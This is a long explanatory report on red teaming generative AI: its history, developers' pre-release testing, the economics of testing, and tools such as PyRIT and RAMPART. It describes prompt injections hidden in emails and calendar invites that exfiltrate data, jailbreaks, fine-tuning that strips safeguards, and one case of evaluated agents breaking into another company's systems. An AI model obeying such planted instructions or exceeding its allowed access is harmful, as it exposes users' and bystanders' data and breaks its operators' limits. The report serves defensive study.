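# Red Teaming Generative AI: What Developers Owe Their Customers and the Wider Community

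## What is red teaming for generative AI?

Red teaming for generative AI is the practice of attacking an AI system, with its owner's permission, to find out how it fails. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Its best-known form is the large language model, such as the one ChatGPT runs on, which learns from vast amounts of text and answers in ordinary language. The companies that build these models attack them before release, or pay others to do it, and then try to fix the failures they find.

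*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to attack an assistant that summarises a person's email. A scammer sends the victim a message with a hidden instruction telling the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and show a certain link. When the victim asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant passes the scammer's message to the language model with the others. The model follows the hidden instruction and includes the link in the summary, which the victim has little reason to doubt. Clicking the link could install malware or give away data.

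A red team acts as the scammer. It writes the email, sends it to a test account and checks whether the link appears, then rewrites the email and tries again. At Microsoft, where Bullwinkel and colleagues work, the red team only looks for failures, and the product teams build the fixes.

Real products have had flaws of this kind. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral) describes one in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An outsider could take data from it by sending a single crafted email, and the victim did not have to click on anything.

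### Penetration tests, benchmarks and audits

Several other kinds of testing are also called red teaming or are easily confused with it. The closest is penetration testing. The *penetration testing* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists seven definitions, most of which involve trying to get past a system's security features. With the email assistant, a penetration tester might try to reach the mail server without a password, or to read one customer's mailbox from another customer's account.

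A red team starts from an adversary's goal. In NIST's *red team exercise* entry, testers simulate an adversary's attempt to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes under real-world conditions, to assess the whole organisation as well as its software. The scammer wants a click and will use any route that gets one. The hidden instruction doesn't crack a password or break encryption, so a test limited to those defences could miss it. The line between red teaming and penetration testing is still blurry, because one of NIST's seven definitions of penetration testing also has testers mimicking real-world attacks.

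A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. A developer could run the same thousand booby-trapped emails through its own assistant and a competitor's, and compare how often each one showed the link. Benchmarks are good for such comparisons, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge, but a dataset can only measure harms its writers had in mind. Red teaming takes far more human effort but can turn up harms that nobody had listed. In one example, their team tested whether a language model could run scams by voice. They talked the model into accepting the job, gave it notes on persuasion, and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. The result was a working prototype of an automated scammer. Such findings can later be used to build new benchmarks.

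NIST's *audit* entry describes an independent review of records and activities to check that an organisation has followed established controls and policies. The email assistant's auditor would ask for the test plan, the logs and proof that engineers had dealt with the flaws on the list, and might never write a hostile email. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) cites an older warning from the security literature that red teaming "is not an audit", because treating it as one can lead people to share less about possible weaknesses.

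### From war games to language models

The term "red teaming" comes from the military. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) instead connects the colour with the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy in American exercises during the Cold War. The idea of appointing someone to attack one's own side is older. Gillespie and colleagues cite the devil's advocate, an office that the Catholic Church created in the thirteenth century to argue against candidates for sainthood.

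According to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency began using red teams in the 1980s to attack classified computer systems and report their weaknesses. Organisations in the 1990s hired "tiger teams" for much the same purpose. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the practice spread through US government agencies, and the tests grew to include breaking into buildings and deceiving staff.

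Red teaming of machine learning systems came later. Microsoft set up one of the first teams in 2018 or 2019. Bullwinkel and colleagues give 2018, as does the team's founder, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, in his SC Media column *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team*. CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026), which draws on interviews with him and a colleague, gives 2019. Both dates are before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

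The team's early targets were mostly classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Attackers fool a classifier by altering its input slightly. In a well-known demonstration, researchers got an image recognition system to mistake a panda for a gibbon. Before ChatGPT came out, the team got access to GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023. Siva Kumar recalls in his SC Media column that the team had to start again because its tools, list of known failures and procedures all stopped working.

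The reasons lie in how language models differ from earlier systems. A classifier chooses from a short list of labels, so the tester knows in advance what a wrong answer looks like. A language model accepts any text and can return any text. It also takes instructions in plain language, so an attacker needs no mathematics. People wrote most of the jailbreaks that circulate on internet forums by hand, and when Microsoft's team searched those forums for the computer-generated jailbreaks that researchers study, it found none. CSO Online quotes Siva Kumar describing the "teenager with a potty mouth" as a type of attacker his team now keeps in mind.

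An attack on ordinary software usually works every time or never, but an attack on a language model might succeed once in a hundred tries, or ninety times, as Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne told CSO Online. Mynavi News' *Copilotにフィッシング攻撃のリスクが判明、AIがだまされる時代に* (2026) covers a test in which the firm Permiso Security sent emails containing hidden instructions to three versions of Microsoft's Copilot. Some of the emails changed the assistant's output, while in other cases Copilot ignored or refused the instructions. The version inside Teams, Microsoft's chat program, was the easiest to manipulate. Because results vary, testers repeat an attack many times and report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the failure they were looking for.

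### Two kinds of failure

Bullwinkel and colleagues sort their team's findings into security and safety. Security failures are the traditional ones, in which someone steals data, obtains passwords or makes a program run commands it should not. Safety failures are harmful outputs, such as hate speech, encouragement of self-harm or sexual material involving children. A plainer name for safety failures is "content harms", which also include false statements that people rely on.

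Security failures can occur outside the model. In one operation, the team tested a service that used AI to process video and found that it relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. An attacker could have uploaded a doctored file to reach the service's internal network. Testers distinguish the model, which produces the outputs, from the system, which also includes the software, data and tools around the model. Sherrets compares the model to an engine and tells his clients to test the entire car.

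Generative AI often produces harmful content without an attacker. Microsoft's team asked an image generator for pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss, without specifying their sex, sent each request 50 times, and labelled the results by hand to see whether they followed stereotypes. The team has also posed as someone grieving or thinking of suicide in long conversations with chatbots. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it "probably worse" for an ordinary user to trigger harmful content by accident than for an attacker to force out the same content. That seems right, since there are more ordinary users and they have no reason to be on guard.

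Air Canada's customer service chatbot described a refund policy for bereaved travellers that did not exist. A customer relied on it, and the airline was liable for the mistake, although nobody had hacked it. The email assistant could also fail without being hacked, for example by telling its user that a meeting is on Tuesday when the message had moved it to Thursday.

This wider range of failures has changed who does the testing. Siva Kumar's team now includes a psychologist, a linguist and a specialist in bioweapons, according to CSO Online.

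### Attacks, agents and openness

The attacks on language models that come up most often are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and enters an input that gets the model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Microsoft's testers found that one model that accepted both images and text usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activity, but often complied when the testers laid the words over an image.

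In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone other than the user, and the user is the victim. The scammer's email, for example, contains instructions that the model follows as if its user had given them. This can happen because the developer's rules, the user's request and the stranger's email all reach the model as text, and language models often struggle to tell instructions from content they should only process. Training and filters help, but Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model that has read untrusted text could produce any output and reveal any private information in that text.

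An AI system can do more damage when it can take actions. The US Defense Department's AI office, the CDAO, uses "agent" to mean a program that relies on a language model for complex tasks that require planning and outside tools. An email assistant that only writes summaries can mislead its user, but one that can also send mail can forward the whole inbox. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes a similar case, in which researchers at Miggo Security hid instructions in a calendar invitation. When the user later asked Google's Gemini assistant an innocent question about the week's meetings, Gemini summarised the private ones, wrote the summary into a new calendar event and returned a harmless reply. In many companies' set-ups, the attacker could read that event. The flaw was fixed after Miggo disclosed it.

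"Open" has two meanings that are easily confused. Open-source software is code that anyone may download, run and change. PyRIT, the toolkit that Microsoft's red team wrote to generate attacks and score the replies, is open source. A model has open weights when its developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy. Many companies publish testing tools but keep their models private. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, note that attackers can study a published model from the inside and that the developer cannot repair it after release. By contrast, when Microsoft changes an email assistant that runs on its own servers, the change can reach every user at once.

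### The people with a stake in the testing

The developer is the company that builds a model or product and decides when to release it. A customer uses the developer's model or builds something on it. Examples are the firm that buys the email assistant for its staff and a start-up that puts the same model inside a travel app. A company can be both. Microsoft sells Copilot, and its red team also tests OpenAI's models before Microsoft offers them through its cloud service.

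Independent researchers look for flaws from outside. Aim Labs, a security research group, discovered the EchoLeak flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the group told Microsoft in January 2025 and published its findings in June, after Microsoft had finished the repair in May. Developers increasingly seek out such researchers. In July 2026, Microsoft announced in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* that it had given unconditional funding to 18 university laboratories on six continents because, it said, no internal team has all the languages and specialist knowledge the work needs.

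Other developers could use what one company learns about hidden instructions to protect their own customers, because their products tend to share the same weaknesses. Permiso tested only Copilot, but Mynavi News reports that rival assistants are expected to be vulnerable to the same trick, and the Gemini case supports this.

Bystanders never chose to use the product. When someone emails a person who uses an AI email assistant, the assistant can read the message, and an attack on the assistant can expose it. The target of an automated scam call is also a bystander, whichever company's model the scammer uses.

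### What the word covers

NIST defines artificial intelligence red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", the same wording as a 2023 US executive order that President Trump later revoked. This definition would cover almost any organised test. Feffer and colleagues compared six red-teaming exercises and found no agreement on scope, method or what counts as success. They suspect that some uses of the term verge on "security theater".

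Some people use the term "red teaming" very narrowly, to mean typing clever prompts that make a model misbehave. Thousands of people signed up to try this on eight language models at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, objects that this leaves out most of what a security tester would call an attack, such as stealing the model. Majumdar and colleagues want a much broader meaning. They see red teaming as an exercise in critical thinking that should begin before anyone builds anything, by asking whether the problem needs AI. Practitioners also disagree. In the interviews behind *Organization Matters* (2025), testers at outside contractors described simulated attacks that look for technical risks, while another participant compared the work to moderating content on the internet.

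Sinha and colleagues treat AI red teaming as a branch of red teaming in computer security, defined by imitating an adversary. They draw on a review of 168 papers that shows little overlap between the two communities. None of the 69 papers on traditional red teams recorded an attack on an AI component, and none of the 99 on AI red teams reported scanning a system for ordinary weaknesses. Opponents reply that AI differs enough from other software to need its own rules, and that borrowed rules could hold back a fast-changing field. But a scammer can exploit a weak point in either the model or the mail server, which favours testing both together.

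In this report, red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, with its owner's permission, in order to find failures. A tester who plays a grieving user is still red teaming, because the tester is looking for a failure. Permission is also part of the definition in computer security, where NIST defines a *red team* as people "authorized and organized" to imitate an attacker. Researchers who probe a product uninvited may use the same methods, but they lack the owner's protection.

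## Why do developers attack their own models before release?

In the February 2024 blog post that introduced PyRIT, Microsoft said its red team had attacked "several high-value generative AI systems and models" over the previous year before customers received them. The word "several" suggests that other systems reached customers without an attack by this team. The post doesn't define "high-value" or explain why the attacks should come before release rather than after.

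In Microsoft Research's later podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Tori Westerhoff, who leads the red team's operations, says her team looks for weaknesses so that product teams can fix them before anyone uses the product. She also says the team works with product developers "before anything ships", which is a broader claim than the blog post made. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the team had tested more than 100 products in over 80 operations by October 2024.

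### What the other developers say

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta now all say they test models before release, and all test more deeply when a model has more dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) is about a model the company rates "Critical" for cybersecurity, which by OpenAI's definition means the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks while it strengthened and tested the protections.

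Anthropic's web page on its voluntary commitments, updated in July 2026, promises safeguards in proportion to the risks and "thorough testing" before new models come out. It says the company "may" use red teaming by its own staff and by outsiders. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) says that the company tests models before and after adding safeguards and releases only those that meet its standards. It also concedes that "no evaluation is exhaustive".

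Google uses red teaming to uncover unexpected risks, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). One Google team, which looks for harmful content, completed over 350 red-teaming exercises in 2025. Like Microsoft's figure of 100 products, this number shows how much testing was done but not what share of products was tested, because it is given without the number of products released.

### Access before release

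Before a model is released, outsiders can attack it only if the developer gives them access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that Anthropic gave testers from two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, access that ordinary customers don't get. The testers received versions of Anthropic's models with no protection, along with prototypes of the filters that block jailbreaks, and they could see the filters' scores while attacking them.

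But the argument from access only shows that a developer must test its model or arrange for someone else to do so, not that its own staff are the best testers. OpenAI gives a reason to doubt that they are in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), where it says that outside testers protect it against blind spots and "self-confirmation". But OpenAI also reviews and approves what those testers publish, so they remain partly dependent on the company they are checking.

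Customers are in an even weaker position. A firm that buys an email assistant can send it hostile emails, but it can't compare the model with and without its safeguards or see which flaws the developer found but didn't fix. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, a document that describes a model's tests and limits. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on April 2 that the company had tested the model before release and that the card was "forthcoming". A week later Google still hadn't published it, so customers had the company's word that it had tested the model but no results.

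If customers can't test the parts of a system they can't see, its developer has a reason to publish test results as well as run the tests. According to Google's 2026 report, the company publishes model cards and accompanied Gemini 3 with a report on severe risks. Meta has also begun to publish safety reports.

### Early repairs

Flaws may be easier to fix before release, and Anthropic's work with the government testers offers some support for this. The testers developed a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, by encoding the conversation so that the filters missed it. Anthropic decided to rebuild the structure of its safeguards instead of blocking only that trick, because the same weakness would have let in other attacks. A change that large is easier when customers don't yet depend on the old design. However, the testers found flaws both before and after release,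 and Anthropic doesn't say when they found this one.

None of these companies compares the cost of early and late repairs. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, tells Microsoft Research that his field lacks such figures. When a company's leaders ask how much harm a new defence will prevent and at what cost, he says, "we find that really hard".

If a model runs on the developer's own servers, repairing a flaw may cost about the same before or after release. Waiting is worse mostly because the flaw can cause harm in the meantime. Microsoft took several months to repair the EchoLeak flaw, and its customers were using Copilot throughout.

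### Releases that cannot be recalled

Developers may be unable to repair an open-weight model after release, and anyone who has downloaded it can remove its safeguards. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, cite experiments in which fewer than 100 training examples undid a model's safety training and recovered harmful abilities. This further training, called fine-tuning, is cheap and runs on powerful consumer hardware. Even harmless examples can weaken the safeguards, so a customer might weaken them by accident. Researchers have tried to make the safeguards harder to remove, but two prominent methods failed when other researchers changed minor details of the fine-tuning.

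A developer therefore needs to know what its model can do after someone has removed its safeguards. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned them to be as dangerous as it could, to see whether they would reach its "High" risk level in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. Outside experts reviewed the method, and OpenAI changed parts of it in response. The experts didn't repeat the experiments because, according to OpenAI, few organisations other than the major AI companies have the infrastructure and skills to do so.

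Meta says it applies the same standards to open and closed models. Because no evaluation is exhaustive, it also watches live traffic for problems that its tests missed. It can't do that when someone runs an open model on their own computer, so an open model has to do better in the tests before release to end up equally safe.

### Raising the attacker's costs

For Bullwinkel and colleagues, the practical goal of red teaming, borrowed from computer security, is to make a successful attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it. They don't claim that red teaming can make a model safe, and they cite theoretical work showing that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will draw it out. Safety training makes such prompts harder to find but doesn't eliminate them.

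Developers attack their own models before release to find and repair weaknesses that attackers could exploit. If each attempt costs an attacker *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a success costs *c*/*p* on average, and the attack is profitable only if a success is worth more than that. Repairing weaknesses lowers *p*, which raises the attacker's average cost. Microsoft repeated this cycle of attack and repair several times on its Phi-3 language models because one round leaves some weaknesses and a repair can create new ones.

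In OpenAI's own tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. As a rough estimate, if attempts were independent and every request that wasn't refused counted as a success, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average with Astra, up from about 2.4 with Sol. OpenAI has additional filters for requests the model doesn't refuse, which should raise the number further.

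Making an attack five times harder still leaves it easy, though, if it was very easy to begin with, and Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that jailbreaking most models took little effort. The first person to find a working jailbreak may spend weeks on it and then post it on a forum, where a thousand others can copy it. Software can also do much of the searching. The government teams that tested Anthropic's filters built a system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

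The value of *G* also varies enormously. A bored teenager will give up sooner than a government that wants to disable a power grid, so a defence that stops the teenager may not stop the government. The argument doesn't apply to a grieving user who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot, because that user isn't weighing costs against gains. The reason to test for that case is that testing might prevent the harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't expect the attacker-cost approach to work alone. They add that laws can raise an attacker's costs by punishing attacks and by requiring better defences across the industry.

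### What makes a system "high-value"?

No developer can test everything. Martin says that "if you defend everything, you're defending nothing", and he recommends a hierarchy of harm. A developer could rank systems by their capabilities, their uses, or their number of users.

Capability is the easiest of these to write into a rule. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards, and OpenAI and Anthropic have similar thresholds. Bullwinkel and colleagues also use capability to decide which tests to skip. Large models can often read instructions in base64, an encoding that turns text into an unreadable string. A small model may not understand it, so testing that model for base64 attacks would probably be "a waste of resources".

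They pay equal attention to how a model will be used. The same model could help someone write short stories or summarise patients' medical records, and a mistake in a medical summary could injure someone. Westerhoff adds that her team adjusts its tests according to which systems and data a product can access and how much people trust it. An agent that can act on the data it reads needs a different test from a chatbot that can't.

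The number of users matters because a common failure in a popular product affects many people. Westerhoff's team looks for the flaw that would "affect people in the largest ways", and Google gives priority to "broad and high-impact attacks" when it tests the agent in its Chrome browser. Neither says how many users would trigger a test. A ranking by users alone would put a hospital tool with 500 users far below a popular image generator, even if the hospital tool could kill someone. "High-value" could also mean valuable to Microsoft, in which case the best-selling products would come first.

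When developers prioritize some tests, they leave others out. When Meta added a mode called Contemplating to its Muse Spark model, in which several agents work together and reason for longer, it didn't repeat all its earlier tests. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* says that it ran a "targeted subset", chosen for relevance to the stronger reasoning. This is sensible if the team has guessed correctly where the new risks are, but a failure elsewhere could go unnoticed until release.

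Language coverage is another gap. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Safety training in English carried over surprisingly well to the other three, but developers can't assume it will do so for languages with much less text online. Google expands its products in phases to allow time for safety work in different languages and regions, which reduces the problem but makes some people wait. Ranking by use also falls short when customers change the use. For example, a clinic may start entering medical records into a tool that its developer tested as a writing assistant.

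Spelda and Stritecky propose reducing the problem by building more small models for single tasks, such as one that LinkedIn uses to match people with jobs, because a narrow task gives testers less to cover. But this approach would not help with general-purpose assistants, which people want because they can do almost anything.

The developer usually sets the risk threshold and judges whether its own model crosses it, which matters most when an honest answer would delay a profitable product. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) says that the model reached Meta's "high risk" threshold before safeguards, that the safeguards reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower", and that Meta therefore released it. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the latest revision of Google's framework but objects that the framework still relies on "internal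 judgment with limited external accountability".

### When a worthwhile test loses the firm money

A hypothetical developer with a new voice model could test whether criminals can use it for automated scam calls, as Microsoft's red team did with its prototype. Testing and repairs would cost 30 and prevent an expected loss of 100. The developer would bear 20 of that loss through lawsuits and lost sales, and the people who answer the calls would bear the other 80.

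The test costs 30 and prevents a loss of 100, so society gains 70. But the developer would bear only 20 of that loss, so paying for the test would leave it 10 worse off. If it counted only its own money, it would skip the test. Economists call the other 80 of the loss an external cost, because it falls on people who have no part in the decision.

A fine, a court award or something similar would change the developer's decision if it shifted more than 10 of the outside loss onto the developer. Someone could also pay the developer more than 10 to run the test, and society would still benefit overall. Martin's agency did something like this when it paid companies for technical work "that the market wouldn't provide".

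Competition makes it more tempting to skip red teaming, because a rival that skips it can charge less. Martin recalls that around 2018, British telecom companies asked the government to turn its polite requests for expensive security work into legal rules, which they wanted to help write. Their boards kept asking whether the work was compulsory and whether competitors were doing it too, and tended to accept the cost if both were true.

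Customers can push some of their losses back onto a developer by asking for refunds or buying elsewhere. Someone who answers a scam call can do neither, and probably doesn't know whose model is being used. Self-interest therefore can't support a duty to outsiders. A developer will run a test that saves it more money than it costs without needing a duty to do so, but it has a financial reason to skip a test when the losses would fall mostly on strangers. A duty to test in those cases has to rest on the harm to those strangers.

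Real developers can't do this sum with much confidence. They can estimate their own losses from past refunds and cancelled contracts, but they know far less about what strangers lose, so the 80 is easy to underestimate. They do sometimes accept large costs. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer. It may have cared about the outsiders, or it may have expected another public failure to cost it much more than 20.

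### Do commercial motives undermine the reasons?

The companies are fairly open about their commercial interest in testing. OpenAI says that outside testing builds trust. Google calls Gemini 3 "our most secure model yet" in the same report that describes its red teaming. Microsoft's blog post discusses the risks of generative AI, then promotes a webinar and the company's security products. On the podcast, Westerhoff tells listeners they can use many of her team's methods through a Microsoft service called the AI Red Teaming Agent.

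Regulation is another motive. Some testing now helps companies comply with it, and Anthropic says one of its frameworks helps it comply with SB 53, a California law. Testing may also help companies prevent stricter rules. Spelda and Stritecky argue that red teaming and safety training improved the public image of AI products and led the 2023 US executive order to accept methods that can't guarantee safety. But they rely largely on the companies' public statements, which can't prove what the companies intended. The telecom companies in Martin's story wanted more regulation, and he was surprised by the "public spiritedness" he found among security firms.

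A company's reason for attacking its own model can be true even if the company profits from giving it. For example, nobody can recall model weights once they have been downloaded. The profit motive matters more for a claim such as "our most secure model yet," because customers can't check it and Google gains if they believe it.

These motives especially distort the choice of what to test. A company that cares about sales and reputation has good reason to look for failures that would embarrass it in front of customers, journalists or legislators, but much less reason to look for phone scams that couldn't be traced back to its model.

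## How does a pre-release red team work, and what can its results prove?

Microsoft's red team starts an operation by asking what harm a product could do once people are using it, then works backwards to the routes an attacker could take. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that this order is more likely to uncover problems that matter in the real world. A team that starts with an attack may only show that it works on a product where it would hurt nobody.

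The team describes each attack in a standard form. Here it is for the email assistant.

| Part of the scheme | What it describes | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or product under attack | An assistant that summarises email |
| Actor | The person the testers imitate | A scammer |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages of the attack, the method at each stage, and the steps for repeating it | Prompt injection through an incoming message |
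| Weakness | The flaw that lets the attack work | The model struggles to tell instructions from content |
| Impact | The harm that follows | The victim clicks a malicious link and loses data |

The actor can also be an ordinary user who means no harm. A tactic is a stage of an attack, such as reconnaissance, and a technique is a way of completing that stage. Where possible, the team takes the names of both from ATT&CK and ATLAS, two public catalogues of attack methods from the American non-profit MITRE. The procedure matters most to the product team, because its engineers have to reproduce the attack to tell whether they have stopped it.

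### From the harm to the repair

Only one of the paper's five case studies includes the repair. It covers a video-processing service that used an outdated copy of FFmpeg. An outsider could gain privileges inside the service through server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests for them. Other machines on the internal network may answer because the requests come from inside.

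The testers scanned the software that the service relied on, then sent the service a doctored video file and checked its replies for details of internal resources. The service's engineers then installed a secure version of FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment with no network access. The update fixed the known vulnerability, and the isolation should limit the damage from future ones.

The last step is to attack again, as the team did with Phi-3, although Bullwinkel and colleagues don't mention a retest of the video service. They also suggest "purple teaming", in which attackers and defenders work continuously alongside each other.

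Harmful content is harder to assess than a software flaw. Engineers can usually reproduce a flaw like the one in FFmpeg, explain it and agree on how serious it is. When a prompt gets a seemingly harmful answer from a chatbot, the testers may not know how often it would do so, why it worked, or which similar prompts would work too. They may also disagree about whether the answer was harmful, so they need a detailed policy to judge it against.

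### How much one team can cover

By October 2024, the team had tested about 100 products, of which 45% were apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*. So about three-quarters were systems with a model inside them, and testing the model alone would miss flaws like the one in FFmpeg.

The number of operations is less certain. Bullwinkel and colleagues put it at more than 80, but in the same month *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) put it at more than 100, although the two papers share many authors. One paper may have counted products as operations. The technology news site DIGIT gives 67 operations for 2024 alone. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) gives more than 100 for 2025, an increase of about half.

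The 2026 report also gives a rough idea of how much the red team leaves out. Microsoft carried out pre-release reviews of nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, and a team that runs about 100 operations a year can attack only a small share of them. The comparison is inexact because the two counts cover periods that overlap by only six months, and one operation can cover several products. Siva Kumar writes in his SC Media column that the team has tested every flagship Copilot and every release of the Phi models. Microsoft reserves the team for new and high-impact technology, and product teams assess the risks of their own work.

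### Automating the attack

Testers who type every prompt by hand can't cover much, because checking one product for one kind of harm means trying several strategies and repeating each one. Microsoft's PyRIT toolkit automates the repetition.

The tester chooses a goal and supplies some harmful requests. A language model generates more of them, and small programs called converters change their form, for example by translating or encoding them. PyRIT sends the results to the product. A scorer then labels each reply as a success or a failure, using fixed rules, a classifier or another language model. In the simplest mode, the process ends there, with every request and reply saved for the tester to read. In the conversational mode, an attacking model uses the reply and its score to write the next message, and continues until it achieves the goal or runs out of turns.

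Lopez Munoz and colleagues tried the conversational mode on Gandalf, a game from the security company Lakera in which players try to persuade a chatbot to reveal a password. The attacking model, GPT-4o, got through the first four of the game's ten levels. When the chatbot on the fourth level refused to give the password, GPT-4o asked for a hint.

The scorer was too lenient at least once. In one published conversation, the chatbot listed the letters of the second-level password, POTENTIAL, but gave the T only once. The scorer marked the password as found, though a human player would still have had a small puzzle to solve. Labelling a harmful reply as safe is a more dangerous error, because a tester may never read that reply. Microsoft acknowledges in its 2026 report that its own researchers found "significant validity gaps" in common red-teaming metrics and in the use of one AI system to judge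 another.

Microsoft says that in one exercise on a Copilot, its team generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the replies in hours instead of weeks. This is plausible, although Microsoft gives no timing for the same exercise done by hand. A whole operation takes much longer. The team used PyRIT at every stage of its work on the Phi-3 models and still spent six weeks preparing prompts and images and testing candidate versions for 15 categories of harm.

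### What still needs people

In the Phi-3 tests, PyRIT simulated an unskilled attacker in long conversations, but people ran the more sophisticated ones by hand. People are also better at combining weaknesses. In one operation, testers used prompts in a language with little training data to discover a product's internal functions. They then hid instructions in content that the product would read, got it to write a script that ran those functions, and used the script to extract private data.

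Judging the replies can take expertise that neither the red team nor a language model has. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that a model can recognise hate speech or explicit sexual content fairly well but is less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity or weapons, so they rely on specialists for such subjects. According to the 2026 report, Microsoft worked over the past year with ten outside firms that have general experience in AI risk and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks such as biological weapons.

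Another reason conversations with distressed users are difficult is that, even with guidelines, someone has to read the conversation and imagine how a grieving person would take it. The team is working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines that describe the situation to simulate, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and rank the possible harm to the user.

Red teaming can harm the people who do it. A tester may have to write as a harasser or a sex trafficker, plan what that person would do, and read what the model produces. Someone testing for hate speech may first have to study hate groups. Gillespie and colleagues compare red teamers with social media moderators, some of whom have developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Red teamers also have to invent the abuse, which can cause "moral injury", the distress of acting against one's own moral code. There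 is little research on red teamers themselves, so nobody knows how common these injuries are, but the comparison with moderators is reason enough to study them.

Employers can take simple precautions, such as warning testers about disturbing material, letting them choose topics, and encouraging breaks. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that testers need mental health support and must be able to step away when they need to. But an employee may not be able to refuse a task, and a confidentiality agreement can prevent a tester from talking about the work. Companies are also moving some of this work to outside contractors, often overseas, who have less job security and fewer protections. For an early project, Anthropic's researchers hired several hundred untrained crowdworkers to provoke a chatbot and rate its answers.

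Volunteers get only the support that an event's organisers choose to provide. Some organisers have called their events safe because nobody used the therapists on call, but people may be too embarrassed to ask for help. Gillespie and colleagues worry that automation could make things worse for the remaining testers by making their work less visible and drawing money away from their care. PyRIT spares people some routine reading, but a person still has to read the replies it can't score reliably, which will include some of the most disturbing ones.

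### Turning a finding into a permanent test

After a red team operation, the lessons often stay in a report while engineers keep changing the product, and a later change can bring back a flaw fixed months before. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* presents RAMPART, a tool for catching flaws that return. The tool, which Microsoft has also published, uses PyRIT's attacks. Security researchers use PyRIT to look for unknown flaws in a finished system, whereas engineers use RAMPART while building a system to check for flaws they can already describe.

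For the email assistant, an engineer would write a small piece of code, called an adapter, to connect RAMPART to the assistant. The test would put an email with a hidden instruction into a test inbox, prompt the assistant for a summary, and check what it did. The test could then run every time an engineer submitted a change to the code, and a failed test could block the change.

A test can only catch problems in what it checks. Microsoft's *pytest Integration*, a page of RAMPART's documentation, distinguishes tests that check only the agent's reply from tests that check which tools the agent used and may also check the side effects. A test that checked only the reply would have missed the Gemini calendar attack, because the reply was harmless.

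Engineers can also use RAMPART after an incident. In *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*, Siva Kumar told Help Net Security that Microsoft's incident team took one reported flaw, generated 100 variants of it, and tested its fixes against all of them. He says this took hours instead of weeks, but again gives no timed comparison. Testing variants is sensible because a filter that blocks only the reported wording would pass a test that used the same wording.

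RAMPART can also run the same test many times, and an engineer might require the agent to be safe in at least 80% of runs.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose that a certain malicious email makes the assistant fail with probability *p*, and that each trial is independent of the others. The chance of *n* safe trials in a row is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

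If the assistant fails 1% of the time, 100 trials have only a 63% chance of revealing a failure. A tester who wants a 95% chance needs 299 trials, or 2,995 if the failure rate is 0.1%. At the lower rate, a scammer who sent the email to 100,000 people who use the same assistant could expect it to work on about 100 of them.

The same formula works in reverse. If a tester runs 300 trials and sees no failures, the true failure rate, *p*, could still be above zero. Setting (1 − *p*)^300 equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound of just under 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, 300 safe trials in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper bound at about 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials.

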